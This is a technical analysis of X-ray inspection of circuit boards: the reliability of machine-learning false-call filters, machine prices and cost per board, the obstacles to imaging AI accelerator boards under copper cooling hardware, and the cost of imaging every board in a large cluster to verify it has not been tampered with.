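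Viscom's *AI based verification* advertises a filter trained on millions of production images, with three modes for introducing it gradually. Each model comes with a performance report, but the company does not advertise an error rate. A buyer could ask for the slip rate on boards made after the training data ended.

### A defect the model has never seen

A filter is least reliable on types of defects that were not in its training data. Its model has learned to separate past defects from past false calls, and a new defect may look more like the false calls. The model can then give the defect a low score and release it. If the defect recurs, the filter may release it on every board.

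The overall slip rate can hide this failure. Suppose a factory tests its filter on 1,000 real defects, including five of a new kind. If the filter releases those five and no others, its slip rate is 0.5%, well within the Siemens target, even though it has missed every example of the new defect.

A few examples of a defect help to train a filter, but they are weak evidence that it catches that defect reliably. Cristaldi and colleagues' image model was 86.2% accurate on the four most common defect types and 82.7% on the full set, which included types with fewer than ten examples. *Artificial Intelligence for Solder Ball Head-In-Pillow Defect Inspection* warns that scarce data can make a network overfit, meaning that it memorises its examples and fails on new ones. The study uses training methods designed for rare defects, but these still need some examples. Even if a filter catches all ten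 known examples of a defect, its true slip rate for that defect could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 examples with no slips.

Zhang and colleagues tested their filter on new board types but not on new kinds of defect. Until someone tests that, the cautious choice is to filter only the joint types for which the factory has many confirmed defects, and to send all other flags to an operator. This reduces the savings. If a stacked package accounts for 4 of a board's 10 false calls and the factory leaves it out of the filter, a filter that releases 73% of the rest removes only 44% of the total.

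## Equipment price and cost per board

For X-ray inspection, a factory pays for the machine, its upkeep and the engineers who program it, as well as the operators. Spread over enough boards, the total comes to a few dollars per board, but any estimate depends on the machine's purchase price, which makers rarely publish.

### What a machine costs

Buyers usually have to ask for a quotation. EMIN.ASIA's dealer listing, *Vitrox V810Ai QX1 Smart 3D AXI System*, shows "Contact" instead of a price. Second-hand listings can be unreliable. For example, CAE Online's *Used VITROX V810 #9239101 for sale* describes a circuit-board machine as medical imaging equipment. Evertiq's *Viscom secures large-scale order* reports an order for X-ray systems worth about €4 million, but Viscom kept the details confidential, so the price per machine is unknown.

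Newcastle University's award notice, *Supply of an X-ray Inspection System for Electronics Manufacture* (2021), records a price of £251,088 before tax (about $345,000 at the time), including delivery, commissioning and at least 12 months of warranty and maintenance. The notice does not specify whether the machine was inline or 3D. The university bought it for a centre that develops prototypes of power electronics and prepares them for production. The machine may well have been offline, since such a centre has less need of a conveyor-fed machine than a factory does.

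Unicomp (日联科技), a Chinese maker, sells much cheaper machines. In its 2025 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (*关于2024年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告*), the company reported selling 740 X-ray machines for chips and electronics in 2024 at a total of RMB 331.9 million, an average of RMB 448,000 (about $62,000) each.

That average covers all machine types. Unicomp's 3D and CT machines cost more than the others, and revenue from them grew by RMB 56.8 million, or 184%, so it was about RMB 88 million. That leaves about RMB 244 million from the other machines. There were fewer than 740 of those, so their average price was at least RMB 330,000, or $46,000. Unicomp did not publish the number of 3D and CT machines, so their price is unknown.

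At the other extreme, the US standards institute NIST agreed in April 2026 to pay $2,050,999 for a machine from Sigray, according to NIST's *CHIPS High-Throughput High-Resolution X-ray Laminography/Tomography System*. The machine examines the inside of chip packages, which requires much finer detail than inspecting most circuit boards.

None of these is a confirmed price for an inline 3D machine, so the working range used here, $300,000 to $1 million, is a judgement. The low end is a little below what Newcastle paid, and the high end is about half the price of NIST's machine. A Chinese machine could cost less.

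### A market short of machines

Buyers in 2026 also had to compete for machines. The Star reported that ViTrox's orders stood at a record 332.4 million Malaysian ringgit (RM) at the end of March. By the end of June they had reached RM562 million, according to Business Today's *Upbeat On ViTrox After Record 3QFY26 Revenue Guidance*. That was about one and a half times ViTrox's expected third-quarter revenue.

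More than RM400 million of ViTrox's backlog was board-inspection equipment, including optical machines, due for delivery within six months. Spending on AI data centres drove the demand. Shortages of X-ray tubes and flat-panel display components were holding back production, though ViTrox had enough stock for its third-quarter deliveries. It was also setting up an assembly site in China to shorten lead times and lower costs.

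Unicomp, like ViTrox, was growing quickly. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 54.6% higher than a year earlier, according to China Securities Journal's *2025年第三季度报告* (2025), although Unicomp also sells machines for inspecting batteries and metal castings.

The evidence for rising prices is weaker. The brokerage Apex Securities predicted in The Star's *ViTrox’s fundamentals to drive earnings growth* (2025) that new products would raise ViTrox's average selling prices. In 2026 Apex added that tight supply gave the company bargaining power over prices.

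An average selling price also rises when customers choose more expensive models, even if no model's price changes. Unicomp's average price for electronics machines rose by 25% between 2023 and 2024, while the share of revenue from 3D and CT machines doubled from 13% to 26%. At ViTrox, net profit rose from 17% of revenue in early 2025 to 19% a year later, according to figures in The Star's *ViTrox upbeat on 2026 after strong 1Q* (2026). ViTrox credited efficiency and a better mix of products. Makers may well be charging more for the same machine, but these figures do not establish it.

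### Upkeep, programming and floor space

The X-ray tube is one of the most expensive parts to replace. NIST's *Microfocus X-ray generator* (2024) records a price of $47,317 for a unit from the Japanese maker Hamamatsu. NIST chose the cheapest offer that met its requirements. A tube for a particular inspection machine could cost more or less.

Nidec's *Ultra High-speed CT X-Ray Inspection Solution* advertises sealed tubes as maintenance-free and cheap to run. A sealed tube needs no new filaments or vacuum pump, but the factory must replace the whole tube when it wears out. If a $47,317 tube lasts 12,000 hours, or two years of heavy use, it costs about $4 an hour.

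Each new board design needs its own program. Converting the design file and developing the program typically takes 4 hours to 1.5 days, according to the dealer's listing for the ViTrox machine. At an assumed $75 an hour and eight hours a day, this costs $300 to $900. That adds $3 to $9 per board over 100 boards, but at most 9 cents per board over 10,000.

Adjusting the limits afterwards can take months, as it did at the factory Mendez and colleagues studied. ViTrox advertises AI tools for programming its *V810Ai QX1*, and these may save some of this work.

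Floor space is a minor cost. GÖPEL electronic lists its X Line at about 1.6 by 1.5 metres and 2.6 tonnes. Even if the machine and the space around it take up 15 square metres at an assumed annual cost of $200 per square metre, the total is $3,000 a year. The weight can be a bigger problem in a building with weak floors.

### The cost of one board

The basic formula is

cost per board = (yearly capital + maintenance + labour) / boards per year

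Suppose a machine costs $600,000 and lasts five years, with no resale value. Capital is $120,000 a year, and annual maintenance at 10% of the purchase price adds $60,000. If the machine inspects boards for 6,000 hours a year, it costs $30 an hour. A board that takes five minutes therefore costs $2.50 to inspect, before labour, and the machine can inspect 72,000 of them a year.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 6,000 hours are realistic for a busy factory, since the schedule that Zhao and colleagues used comes to about 6,300 hours a year. The maintenance allowance is harder to check, but replacing a $47,317 tube every two years would use about 40% of it. Financing the machine at 8% interest would raise the cost from $2.50 to about $2.92.

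Utilisation matters as much as the purchase price, because capital costs the same whether or not the machine is running. The table gives the cost of a five-minute board before labour, with maintenance also fixed at 10% a year:

| Hours of inspection a year | Boards a year | $300,000 machine | $600,000 machine | $1 million machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 72,000 | $1.25 | $2.50 | $4.17 |
| 4,000 | 48,000 | $1.88 | $3.75 | $6.25 |
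| 2,000 | 24,000 | $3.75 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| 500 | 6,000 | $15.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 |

The maintenance figure in the bottom row is somewhat too high, because a tube that runs for 500 hours a year wears out more slowly. But even without maintenance, a $600,000 machine would cost $20 per board at that volume.

Labour cost depends mainly on the number of flags. The 20,000-joint board in the earlier example had 10 false calls and 6.5 real flags. If an operator costs $40 an hour and spends 10 seconds on each flag, the review takes 165 seconds and costs $1.83. Adding the cost of the $600,000 machine at full use brings the total to $4.33 per board.

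At 4,000 ppm of false calls, the same board would have 86.5 flags. Reviewing them would take more than 14 minutes and cost $9.61, almost four times the cost of the machine time. The factory would need nearly three operators to keep up with one machine. These figures assume that operators have other work when no flags are waiting. An operator who sits at one machine all day costs $3.33 per five-minute board, however few flags there are.

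Under the same assumptions, the machine-learning filter that released 73% of false calls and 10% of real defects removes about 8 flags from the 20,000-joint board, which saves 89 cents. It also lets through up to 0.65 more defects per board, so it saves money overall only if each of those defects costs the factory less than about $1.40 on average. Many will cost far more, because someone has to find and repair them after a later test.

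### Does inspection pay for itself?

Inspection also saves money by catching defects before they reach more expensive tests. Groome's undated article *Adding AXI to a PCBA Test Process* models this trade-off for a factory that makes 10,000 boards a year. Each board is worth $5,000 and has 2,000 components and 15,000 solder joints.

Groome assumes 235 defects per million joints and 160 electrical defects per million components, or about 3.8 defects per board. Without AXI, the boards go straight to in-circuit test, then functional test, a stress test under harsh conditions and a system test. In-circuit test can reach 80% of the board, the functional and stress tests 50% each, and the system test 25%. Finding and repairing a defect costs substantially more at each later stage.

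The model compares this with two types of AXI machine. Groome puts false calls at 2,000 to 10,000 ppm for laminography and uses 4,000 ppm in the example. For one type of tomosynthesis, Groome says they are almost always below 500 ppm. The tomosynthesis machine has a fixed source and a large detector divided into nine regions, so it can take nine views of each joint by moving only the board.

| | No AXI | AXI, 4,000 ppm false calls | AXI, 500 ppm false calls |
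|---|---|---|---|
| False calls per board | – | 60 | 7.5 |
| Real defects flagged per board | – | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Defects reaching in-circuit test, per board | 3.85 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Test and inspection cost per year | $588,969 | $726,153 | $491,024 |
| Cost per board | $58.90 | $72.62 | $49.10 |

Laminography raises the yearly cost by $137,184, while tomosynthesis lowers it by about $98,000. Groome worked for Teradyne, which sold the tomosynthesis machine, so the inputs to these estimates need checking.

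The most obvious omission from Groome's list of costs is the machine's purchase price. The list covers verification, repair, scrap, retesting and field failures. The $600,000 machine in the earlier example costs $180,000 a year, including maintenance. If the factory used it only for these 10,000 boards, the $98,000 saving would become an $82,000 loss. The factory would need to make about 18,400 such boards a year to break even.

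A factory with other products to inspect could share the machine. At five minutes each, the 10,000 boards would take 833 hours, which costs $25,000 at $30 an hour. That leaves a saving of about $73,000.

The saving also depends heavily on the false call rate. If costs rise linearly with that rate between Groome's two cases, AXI stops saving money at about 2,000 ppm, even if the machine is free. Mendez and colleagues regard 1,500 to 2,000 ppm as good practice, so an ordinary factory could easily exceed the break-even rate. ViTrox specifies 500 to 1,000 ppm for a recent machine, which would keep most of the saving if a factory achieved it on its own boards.

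The false call rate depends on both the type of machine and how well programmers set the limits. At one site in the Flextronics trial, a tomosynthesis machine made as many false calls as the laminography machine, though on unusually difficult packages.

Part of the gap between the two machines comes from an assumption about how often operators wrongly pass flagged defects. Both machines flag the same 3.42 real defects and miss about 0.43. Operators must wrongly pass about 10% of the flagged defects for 0.77 defects to reach in-circuit test, and 25% for 1.28 to reach it. The direction of this difference agrees with the experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, but Groome cites no measurements of operators to support either percentage.

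Groome attributes much of laminography's extra cost to false repairs and scrapped components, but the number of false repairs is unclear. According to the article, operators misdiagnose "3 ppm of false failures" as real. If that means 3 per million false calls, the 600,000 false calls a year would lead to about two unnecessary repairs, far too few to explain the cost. If it means 3 per million joints, there would be 450 a year, which could explain a large part of it.

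Scrapped boards matter much less in the model. Each repair succeeds 85% of the time, and technicians can try five times, so only 0.0076% of defects end with a scrapped board. Without AXI, about three boards worth a total of $15,000 are scrapped each year. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but two failed repairs may damage the pads and make a third failure more likely.

The defect rate matters more. At 50 defects per million joints, the level of the best factories in Oresjo's study, AXI would have about a fifth as many bad joints to find but would make just as many false calls. By the same straight-line estimate, the saving at 500 ppm would almost disappear, even before counting the price of the machine.

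The cost of failures in customers' hands could outweigh all of these. Groome calculates that the defects left after all tests without AXI should cost about $100 million a year in failures and returns. Groome says the actual cost is much lower because many defects are in spare power connections or unused parts and never cause a failure. The model's total yearly cost without AXI is $588,969, so it can include less than 0.6% of that $100 million.

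X-ray inspection with tomosynthesis leaves 14.9 defects per million opportunities, compared with 30.1 after all the tests without AXI. This removes at least half of the potential $100 million cost. If only 1% of that cost were real, AXI would save about $500,000 a year in field failures alone, enough to pay for a $600,000 machine in little more than a year. Laminography also leaves fewer defects than electrical tests alone, so it might pay for itself too, despite its false calls.

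## Why accelerator boards are harder to inspect

Boards for AI chips are often larger and thicker than those in makers' published examples, and contain more copper. Once assembled, they also have heat sinks or liquid-cooled plates over the joints that most need checking.

### Modules, baseboards and rack-scale boards

An accelerator module is a small board with an AI chip on top and connectors underneath. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, publishes a common format, OAM, for these modules. Its *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* (2022) describes a module that measures 102 × 165 mm, has a board 1.57 to 3.2 mm thick and weighs at most 2 kg with its heat sink. The *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* lengthens the module to 170 mm and raises the maximum power from 700 to 1,000 watts.

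Eight modules plug into a baseboard. *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes NVIDIA's baseboard, which measures 553 × 416 mm and also has four switch chips that connect the modules. With all its modules and heat sinks, it is 153 mm tall and weighs about 31.8 kg. AMD lists 553 × 417 mm for its MI350X baseboard. The sizes are similar because the Open Compute Project planned to base its own standard baseboard on NVIDIA's (Open Compute Project, *NVIDIA Contributes H100 Tensor Core-based HGX Baseboard Physical Spec*).

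Many newer systems fill a whole rack and have no eight-module baseboard. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks have 18 compute trays, each holding four GPUs and two CPUs (Norton, 2025, *Case Study*). Their successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, was in full production by August (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*).

Chu, Patel and Nishball (*Vera Rubin*, 2026) report that each Vera Rubin compute tray has two main boards, called Strata, each holding two GPUs, one CPU and eight memory sockets. A vertical board called the midplane connects the Strata boards to four network boards and several smaller ones at the front of the tray. They estimate that a Vera Rubin rack has about 2.3 times the total area of high-grade circuit board of a GB300 rack.

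These boards can have many layers. TrendForce's *Rubin’s Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs* (2025) puts the board in the switch tray at 24 layers, and the midplane and network boards at up to 104. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* describes the main board as "extremely thick". NVIDIA has not published the main board's dimensions or weight.

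Makers do not publish joint counts either. An OAM 2.0 module has two connectors with 688 pins each, attached by solder balls, so it has at least 1,376 hidden joints before counting the AI chip. If the chip's package is 70 mm square with balls 1 mm apart, it has room for about 4,900 more. If the module also has 1,000 to 2,000 small parts with two joints each, the total is roughly 8,000 to 10,000.

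On a baseboard for eight such modules, the matching connectors alone have 11,008 joints. Power parts and other chips could easily bring the total to 20,000 or more. Mendez and colleagues studied a 20,744-joint board that was slightly smaller than one of these baseboards.

### Copper and cooling hardware

Copper absorbs X-rays much more strongly than aluminium. At 80 keV, an energy within the range these machines use, NIST's tables give an attenuation coefficient of about 0.68 per millimetre for copper and 0.054 for aluminium. Putting these into the attenuation law gives the share of the beam that gets through:

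| Thickness | Copper | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 50% | 95% |
| 3 mm | 13% | 85% |
| 5 mm | 3.3% | 76% |
| 10 mm | 0.1% | 58% |

The detector needs about 30 times the exposure behind 5 mm of copper to collect as many X-rays as it would with no metal in the way, but only 1.3 times behind 5 mm of aluminium. The base of an aluminium heat sink is therefore a minor problem, while a copper base of the same thickness can make inspection impractical.

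Omron's *How to Achieve Next-Level Clarity for Complex GenAI Server Boards* (2026) recommends a high X-ray voltage and several angles for difficult spots, but both have drawbacks. Raising the energy from 80 to 100 keV increases the share of the beam that gets through 5 mm of copper from 3.3% to 13%, but it also makes solder more transparent. A void that removes 0.12 mm of tin makes a spot about 30% brighter than its surroundings at 80 keV, and only 16% brighter at 100 keV. Tilting the beam lengthens its path through the metal. At 50° from vertical, 5 mm of copper is effectively 7.8 mm thick and lets through only 0.5% of the beam at 80 keV. The most tilted views, which are the most useful for finding head-in-pillow defects, therefore lose the most X-rays.

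Vera Rubin's cooling makes X-ray inspection particularly awkward. Chu and colleagues report that a single cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, covers the entire Strata board. The plate is copper, at least over the GPUs, where its channels are 0.1 mm apart. In a 2D image, about six channels would overlap each 0.6 mm solder ball, and their stripes could be mistaken for features in the solder. A 3D scan would blur most of this pattern, because the plate is several millimetres above the balls.

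A liquid metal containing indium fills the gap between the GPU's lid and the cold plate. Indium is next to tin in the periodic table and has almost the same density, so it absorbs X-rays about as well as solder does. If the layer were 0.1 mm thinner in one spot, a 2D image would show a bright patch much like the one caused by a void in the solder ball below.

### Inside the board and the package

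The copper inside the board also blocks X-rays, though less than a copper cold plate does. A Strata board draws about 4,800 watts, compared with 3,000 for its predecessor, and each GPU can use 2,300 watts. At about 1 volt, that is about 2,300 amps per GPU, which requires a lot of copper. According to Chu and colleagues, most of the layers NVIDIA added to the board carry power, and their copper is much thicker than that of the signal layers.

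If 12 of a board's 24 layers are solid copper planes, each 0.035 mm thick, the planes total 0.42 mm of copper and let through 75% of the beam. A 104-layer board with 52 such planes has 1.8 mm of copper and lets through 29%, so it needs about 3.5 times the exposure of a board with no copper planes. A solid plane dims the image evenly, but gaps in the planes and copper-lined holes add patterns that the software has to separate from the joints.

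One advantage of a thicker board is that a 3D scan can separate its two sides more easily, because the shadows of parts on the underside shift further when the view is tilted. At a tilt of 30°, they shift by 1.8 mm on a 3.2 mm board, compared with 0.9 mm on a 1.57 mm board.

A large AI package contains joints at several more depths. Typically, tiny bumps connect the processor and memory chips to a thin layer of wiring, larger bumps connect that layer to the package's base, and solder balls connect the base to the board. TRI advertises a machine that can inspect package bumps 70 to 140 µm wide. With 11 µm pixels, a 70 µm bump is about six pixels across, whereas a 0.6 mm ball is about 55. A board factory can leave inspection of the bumps to the package maker, but the bumps still appear in the factory's X-ray images, superimposed on the balls.

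Rubin's package has a stiffener and a two-part metal lid to keep it from warping. These should make head-in-pillow defects less likely, but they put more metal in the X-ray beam.

Press-fit connectors need a different check because their pins grip the sides of copper-lined holes without solder, so the typical fault is a bent or crushed pin. Omron warns that 2D scans miss such pins and that soldered through-hole joints need a scan of the hole's full depth. NVIDIA's eight-GPU baseboard has 944 contacts in its data connectors alone, according to Norton and Ober's figures, and high-speed connectors of this type are usually press-fit.

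Factories normally press these connectors in after soldering, so an X-ray taken straight after the oven misses them. A later X-ray can capture them, but the board then has taller parts. A factory that wants good images of both soldered and pressed-in joints may have to scan the board twice.

### Which machines can take these boards

The standard version of Omron's VT-X750 is large enough for a 553 × 416 mm baseboard, but its weight limit is 4 kg, or 8 kg as an option. The bare board would weigh about 1.7 to 3.5 kg, assuming a thickness of 3 to 5 mm and a density of 2.5 to 3 g/cm³. With parts added, it could exceed the 4 kg limit.

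Makers sell larger models for such boards, including Omron's XL and ViTrox's *V810Ai S2 XLW*:

| Machine | Largest board | Weight limit | Board thickness | Pixel size or resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omron VT-X750 | 610 × 515 mm | 4 kg, or 8 kg as an option | 0.4–5 mm | 3 or 6 µm to 30 µm, depending on version |
| Omron VT-X750-XL | 1200 × 610 mm | 15 kg | 0.4–15 mm | 10–30 µm |
| ViTrox V810Ai S2 XLW | 1321 × 1321 mm | 25 kg | 1.5–10 mm | 11–19 µm |
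| TRI TR7600 SIII Plus | 800 × 350 mm | 12 kg | Not stated | 2–20 µm |

None of these machines can take NVIDIA's baseboard with its modules and heat sinks attached. At 31.8 kg, it is too heavy even for the ViTrox machine, and at 153 mm, it is far too tall for any of them. Omron lists 40 mm of clearance above the board, with 90 mm as an option. ViTrox allows 50 mm at 19 µm resolution, but only 14 mm at 11 µm.

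Even without its modules, the baseboard is too wide for the TRI machine. The small module is too narrow for the XLW, which needs a carrier for anything under 127 mm wide. An Omron XL can take a single module, because its minimum board size is 100 × 50 mm.

Large-board models often lack the finest resolution. The limit is 10 µm on Omron's XL, compared with 3 µm on one version of the standard machine. The XLW is limited to 11 µm, while ViTrox (2026) advertises up to 2 µm for its QX1, which is aimed partly at heavily shaded parts. The TRI machine offers 2 µm and takes boards up to 800 mm long, but the company does not say whether the finest setting works across the largest boards.

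A resolution of 10 or 11 µm is enough to show bridges and most voids in full-sized solder balls, but it is a poor choice for the bumps inside a package or for very thin gaps.

ViTrox specifies that its machine can detect a short 0.045 mm wide and solder 0.0127 mm thick, but only if nothing near the feature absorbs more X-rays than an ordinary multilayer board does, so these limits do not apply under a copper heat sink. Fieldhouse spoke to SMT007 Magazine about imaging through thick heat sinks but did not specify their metal, their thickness or the time needed.

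Warp is another limit. The standard Omron machine accepts boards with less than 2 mm of warp, and the XL accepts less than 3 mm. A bow of only 0.4% along a 553 mm baseboard is 2.2 mm.

### Estimated cycle times

Makers have not published inspection times for accelerator modules or baseboards, so the best available estimate comes from scaling up the times for other boards. An OAM 2.0 module has an area of 173 cm², and NVIDIA's baseboard has 2,300 cm². The table gives four cases, all without heat sinks, cold plates or loading time:

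| Case | Assumed speed | Module | Baseboard without modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 19.2 cm² per second | 9 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Like a server motherboard | 8.1 cm² per second | 21 seconds | 4.7 minutes |
| Fine pixels | 2.6 seconds per 6.7 cm² field | 68 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Fine pixels and heavy copper | 7.8 seconds per 6.7 cm² field | 3.4 minutes | 45 minutes |

The best case uses Omron's rate for its 160 × 240 mm example board. Omron specifies that this board's two large BGAs have 2,000 to 3,000 pins each, so it is reasonably demanding. But the rate probably depends on pixels of nearly 30 µm, which may be good enough for finding bridges and missing balls. The best case also assumes that the accelerator board needs no extra views or exposure.

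The second rate comes from MiTAC's 2015 test of a server motherboard. The motherboard is the closest match to an accelerator board, though the accelerator board probably has more copper and the X-ray machine used in the test is old.

The fine-pixel case assumes 10 µm pixels and a detector with 6.7 million of them, so each field covers 6.7 cm². A module then needs at least 26 fields and a baseboard at least 344, not counting overlap between fields. The 2.6 seconds per field is the earlier estimate for Omron's current machine. Using it here assumes the machine is as fast at 10 µm as at its coarser settings.

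The slow case triples the time per field, which is roughly the increase in exposure that 1.8 mm of copper in the board would require. This is pessimistic for a 24-layer board, which would need only about a third more exposure. It is also pessimistic if much of the 2.6 seconds is spent moving rather than exposing. However, the slow case leaves out second scans for press-fit pins and repeat scans at a finer resolution.

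Loading a small board by conveyor adds about 4 seconds, which matters for a 9-second scan but not for a 15-minute one. A heavy board that staff have to load by hand would take longer.

A factory could shorten the baseboard times by skipping empty areas. The Open Compute Project reserves a 103 × 171 mm zone under each module, where the top of the baseboard can hold only connectors and mounting hardware. Eight such zones take up 61% of the board. The machine needs to image only the connectors in those zones if the underside there is also empty, but skipping areas saves little time if the underside is full of power components.

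Scanning through a copper cold plate would take far longer than in any of these cases. If exposure takes 1 of the 2.6 seconds per field, and a 5 mm copper plate makes the exposure 30 times longer, each field would take about 32 seconds, a module 14 minutes and a baseboard three hours. Any memory chips between the X-ray source and the plate would also receive 30 times the dose. A dose of 15 milligray, which some ViTrox customers see on ordinary boards, would rise to 450, above the strict limit of 30.

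### A bare board and a board from a server

Factories have only a brief opportunity to X-ray a Vera Rubin board before its cooling hardware goes on. They used to fit cold plates when they assembled the tray, but they now attach them to each board right after making it, according to Chu and colleagues. An X-ray machine at the end of the soldering line can still image the bare board, but a customer who receives the finished board would have to take it apart first.

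Removing a baseboard from a server takes a lot of work. Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard*, for a system with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, requires a trained technician, two people and a lift that can carry 181 kg. The workers switch off the server, disconnect it and pull out the large internal unit that holds the GPUs. They then disconnect the baseboard's cables, remove every GPU with its heat sink, take the cover off the switch chips' heat sink and loosen 17 screws. The switch chips' heat sink is still on the baseboard after these steps.

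The GPU modules also come out with their heat sinks on. Removing the heat sinks would give a better image but risks damaging the chips. The Open Compute Project notes that the chips on many modules have no protective lid and can break under uneven pressure, so it recommends tightening the heat sink's screws diagonally in several stages. The technician would normally also have to clean off and replace the heat-conducting material between the chip and the heat sink.

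Vera Rubin trays should be easier to take apart, because the boards plug into the midplane without cables. NVIDIA's chief executive said assembly takes 5 minutes, down from 2 hours. *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* (Wong, 2025) describes standard electrical and coolant connections on both sides of the tray's centre. But each Strata board comes out with its cold plate attached, and removing the plate means breaking the liquid-metal layer and replacing it afterwards.

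Leaving the boards in the tray would avoid this work. A one-rack-unit tray is about 44 mm high, which might just fit within ViTrox's 50 mm clearance at 19 µm. But the beam would have to pass through the cold plates, the coolant pipes and the tray's metal floor, and in some places through two stacked network boards. The tray could also exceed the machine's 25 kg weight limit.

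## Imaging every accelerator board in a large cluster

Factories X-ray circuit boards to find bad solder. Someone who distrusts a cluster's supplier or owner could use the same machines to check its boards for alterations, but a cluster has tens of thousands of boards, and an alteration can look nothing like a solder defect.

### Who might want the images

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals for how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. Part of an inspector's job could be to look for tampering. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a version in which inspectors pick chips at random by their unique identifiers, the data centre gives them access, and they verify that nobody has tampered with those chips. *International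 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a registry from which inspectors could select the chips, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests examining some chips midway through production.

It is less clear how inspectors would recognise tampering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be easy if the chips are designed to show signs of tampering. For hardware that nobody trusts, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest overseeing its manufacture or destroying a random sample of chips by taking them apart layer by layer and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers ordinary physical inspection deployable now, though labour-intensive,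 but places destructive testing in a level of assurance that is not yet feasible.

X-raying whole boards would fall between a visual check and destructive testing. It would extend these proposals, which are mainly about chips. It could also expose cruder deceptions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an alleged smuggling scheme that used non-working server replicas with copied labels to pass on-site inspection. An X-ray would probably reveal such a replica, but switching the server on would be quicker.

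The nearest public example of imaging hardware for security comes from Apple. Its post *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run AI models for iPhones and other devices. During manufacturing, Apple writes, "we inventory and perform high-resolution imaging of the components of the PCC node". Staff then seal each server and activate its tamper switch. The post is undated, but the security firm Trail of Bits quoted it in June 2024, in *PCC*.

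Apple does not mention X-rays, and "high-resolution imaging" could mean photographs. It also does not specify the resolution or what it compares the images with. When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams check them again while an outside observer watches. Apple does not say whether this second check includes new images. Each server that passes receives a certificate, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

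### 50,000 boards at five minutes each

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators on 50,000 boards. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system puts two accelerators on each Strata board and 36 boards in a rack, so the cluster would fill 1,389 racks. An imaging time of five minutes per board is within the range estimated earlier for accelerator boards without their cooling hardware.

machine-hours = 50,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 4,170

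Ten machines running 20 hours a day would finish in three weeks.

If each board has 20,000 joints, the machines inspect a billion joints. At 500 ppm they make 500,000 false calls, or ten per board. Reviewing each call for 30 seconds takes five minutes per board, the same as the inspection, and adds another 4,170 hours in total. Ten reviewers would have to work whenever the ten machines were running.

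This leaves out real solder defects, which should be rare on boards that have already passed factory tests. It also leaves out the midplane and four network boards in each of the 25,000 trays, which add 125,000 boards that somebody could alter.

The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Low | Base | High | Hours at low value | Hours at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging time per board | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 830 | 37,500 |
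| False call rate | 100 ppm | 500 ppm | 4,000 ppm | 830 | 33,300 |
| Review time per flag | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 1,390 | 16,700 |
| Joints per board | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2,080 | 8,330 |

The first row gives machine-hours and the others give review hours. Imaging time and the false call rate have the largest individual effects. At 45 minutes a board, ten machines would take about six months, and it would take 90 machines to finish in three weeks. At 4,000 ppm, each machine would need eight reviewers.

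Review time is harder to predict than imaging time because it is the product of three inputs. It ranges from about 140 hours with all three at their low values to 267,000 hours with all three at their high values. Imaging takes between 830 and 37,500 hours if the boards have no copper cold plates on them. With the plates on, the ten machines would need about two years if each board took three hours, the estimate for a baseboard.

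### Costs at the factory and after installation

The base case costs about $292,000, or $5.83 per board, at the rates used earlier of $30 per hour of machine time and $40 per hour of review. The machine rate is based on the machines staying busy for five years. If an inspectorate bought ten $600,000 machines for this job alone and could not resell them, it would spend $6 million on machines, or $120 per board.

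Either sum is small compared with the price of the cluster. At an assumed $50,000 per accelerator, including servers, networking and buildings, the cluster costs $5 billion. The inspection would cost 0.006% of that, or about 0.12% if the inspectorate had to buy the machines.

Inspecting boards that are already in use costs far more, mainly because someone has to remove them. If removing a Strata board and its cold plate, refitting both and testing the result takes four hours, the whole cluster would take 200,000 hours. A hundred technicians working eight hours a day would need 250 working days, or about a year. At $75 an hour, their labour would cost $15 million.

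At that pace, only 200 boards a day would reach the X-ray room, and one machine could image them in 17 hours, so buying more machines would not speed up the inspection. Even if removing and refitting a board took one hour, the same technicians would need three months.

The cluster also loses computing time. If its $5 billion price is spread over five years, each day of the whole cluster's time costs $2.7 million. Suppose nine technicians work through all 36 boards of a rack in two days. Each rack is then out of use for two days, which costs $5.5 million across the whole cluster. About 11 racks, or 0.8% of the cluster, would be out at any one time.

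Removing boards one at a time would waste much more chip time than shutting down the entire cluster. Baker assumes, for a rough estimate, that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day, somewhat more than the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack. If removing each of the 50,000 boards did the same, the lost time would cost $137 million, compared with $57 million for a three-week shutdown of the whole cluster.

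Accidental damage could be the largest expense. If technicians ruin 1% of the boards and each costs $60,000 to replace, the loss is $30 million.

| Cost | At the factory | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | $0.13 million | $0.13 million |
| Review | $0.17 million | $0.17 million |
| Removal and refitting | – | $15 million |
| Lost computing time | – | $5.5 million |
| Damaged boards | – | $30 million |
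| Total | $0.29 million | $51 million |
| Share of cluster price | 0.006% | 1.0% |

The labour, damage and price figures are assumptions, and the damage rate in particular could easily be several times higher or lower. But imaging and review make up less than 1% of the total after installation, so a tenfold error in either would hardly change that total.

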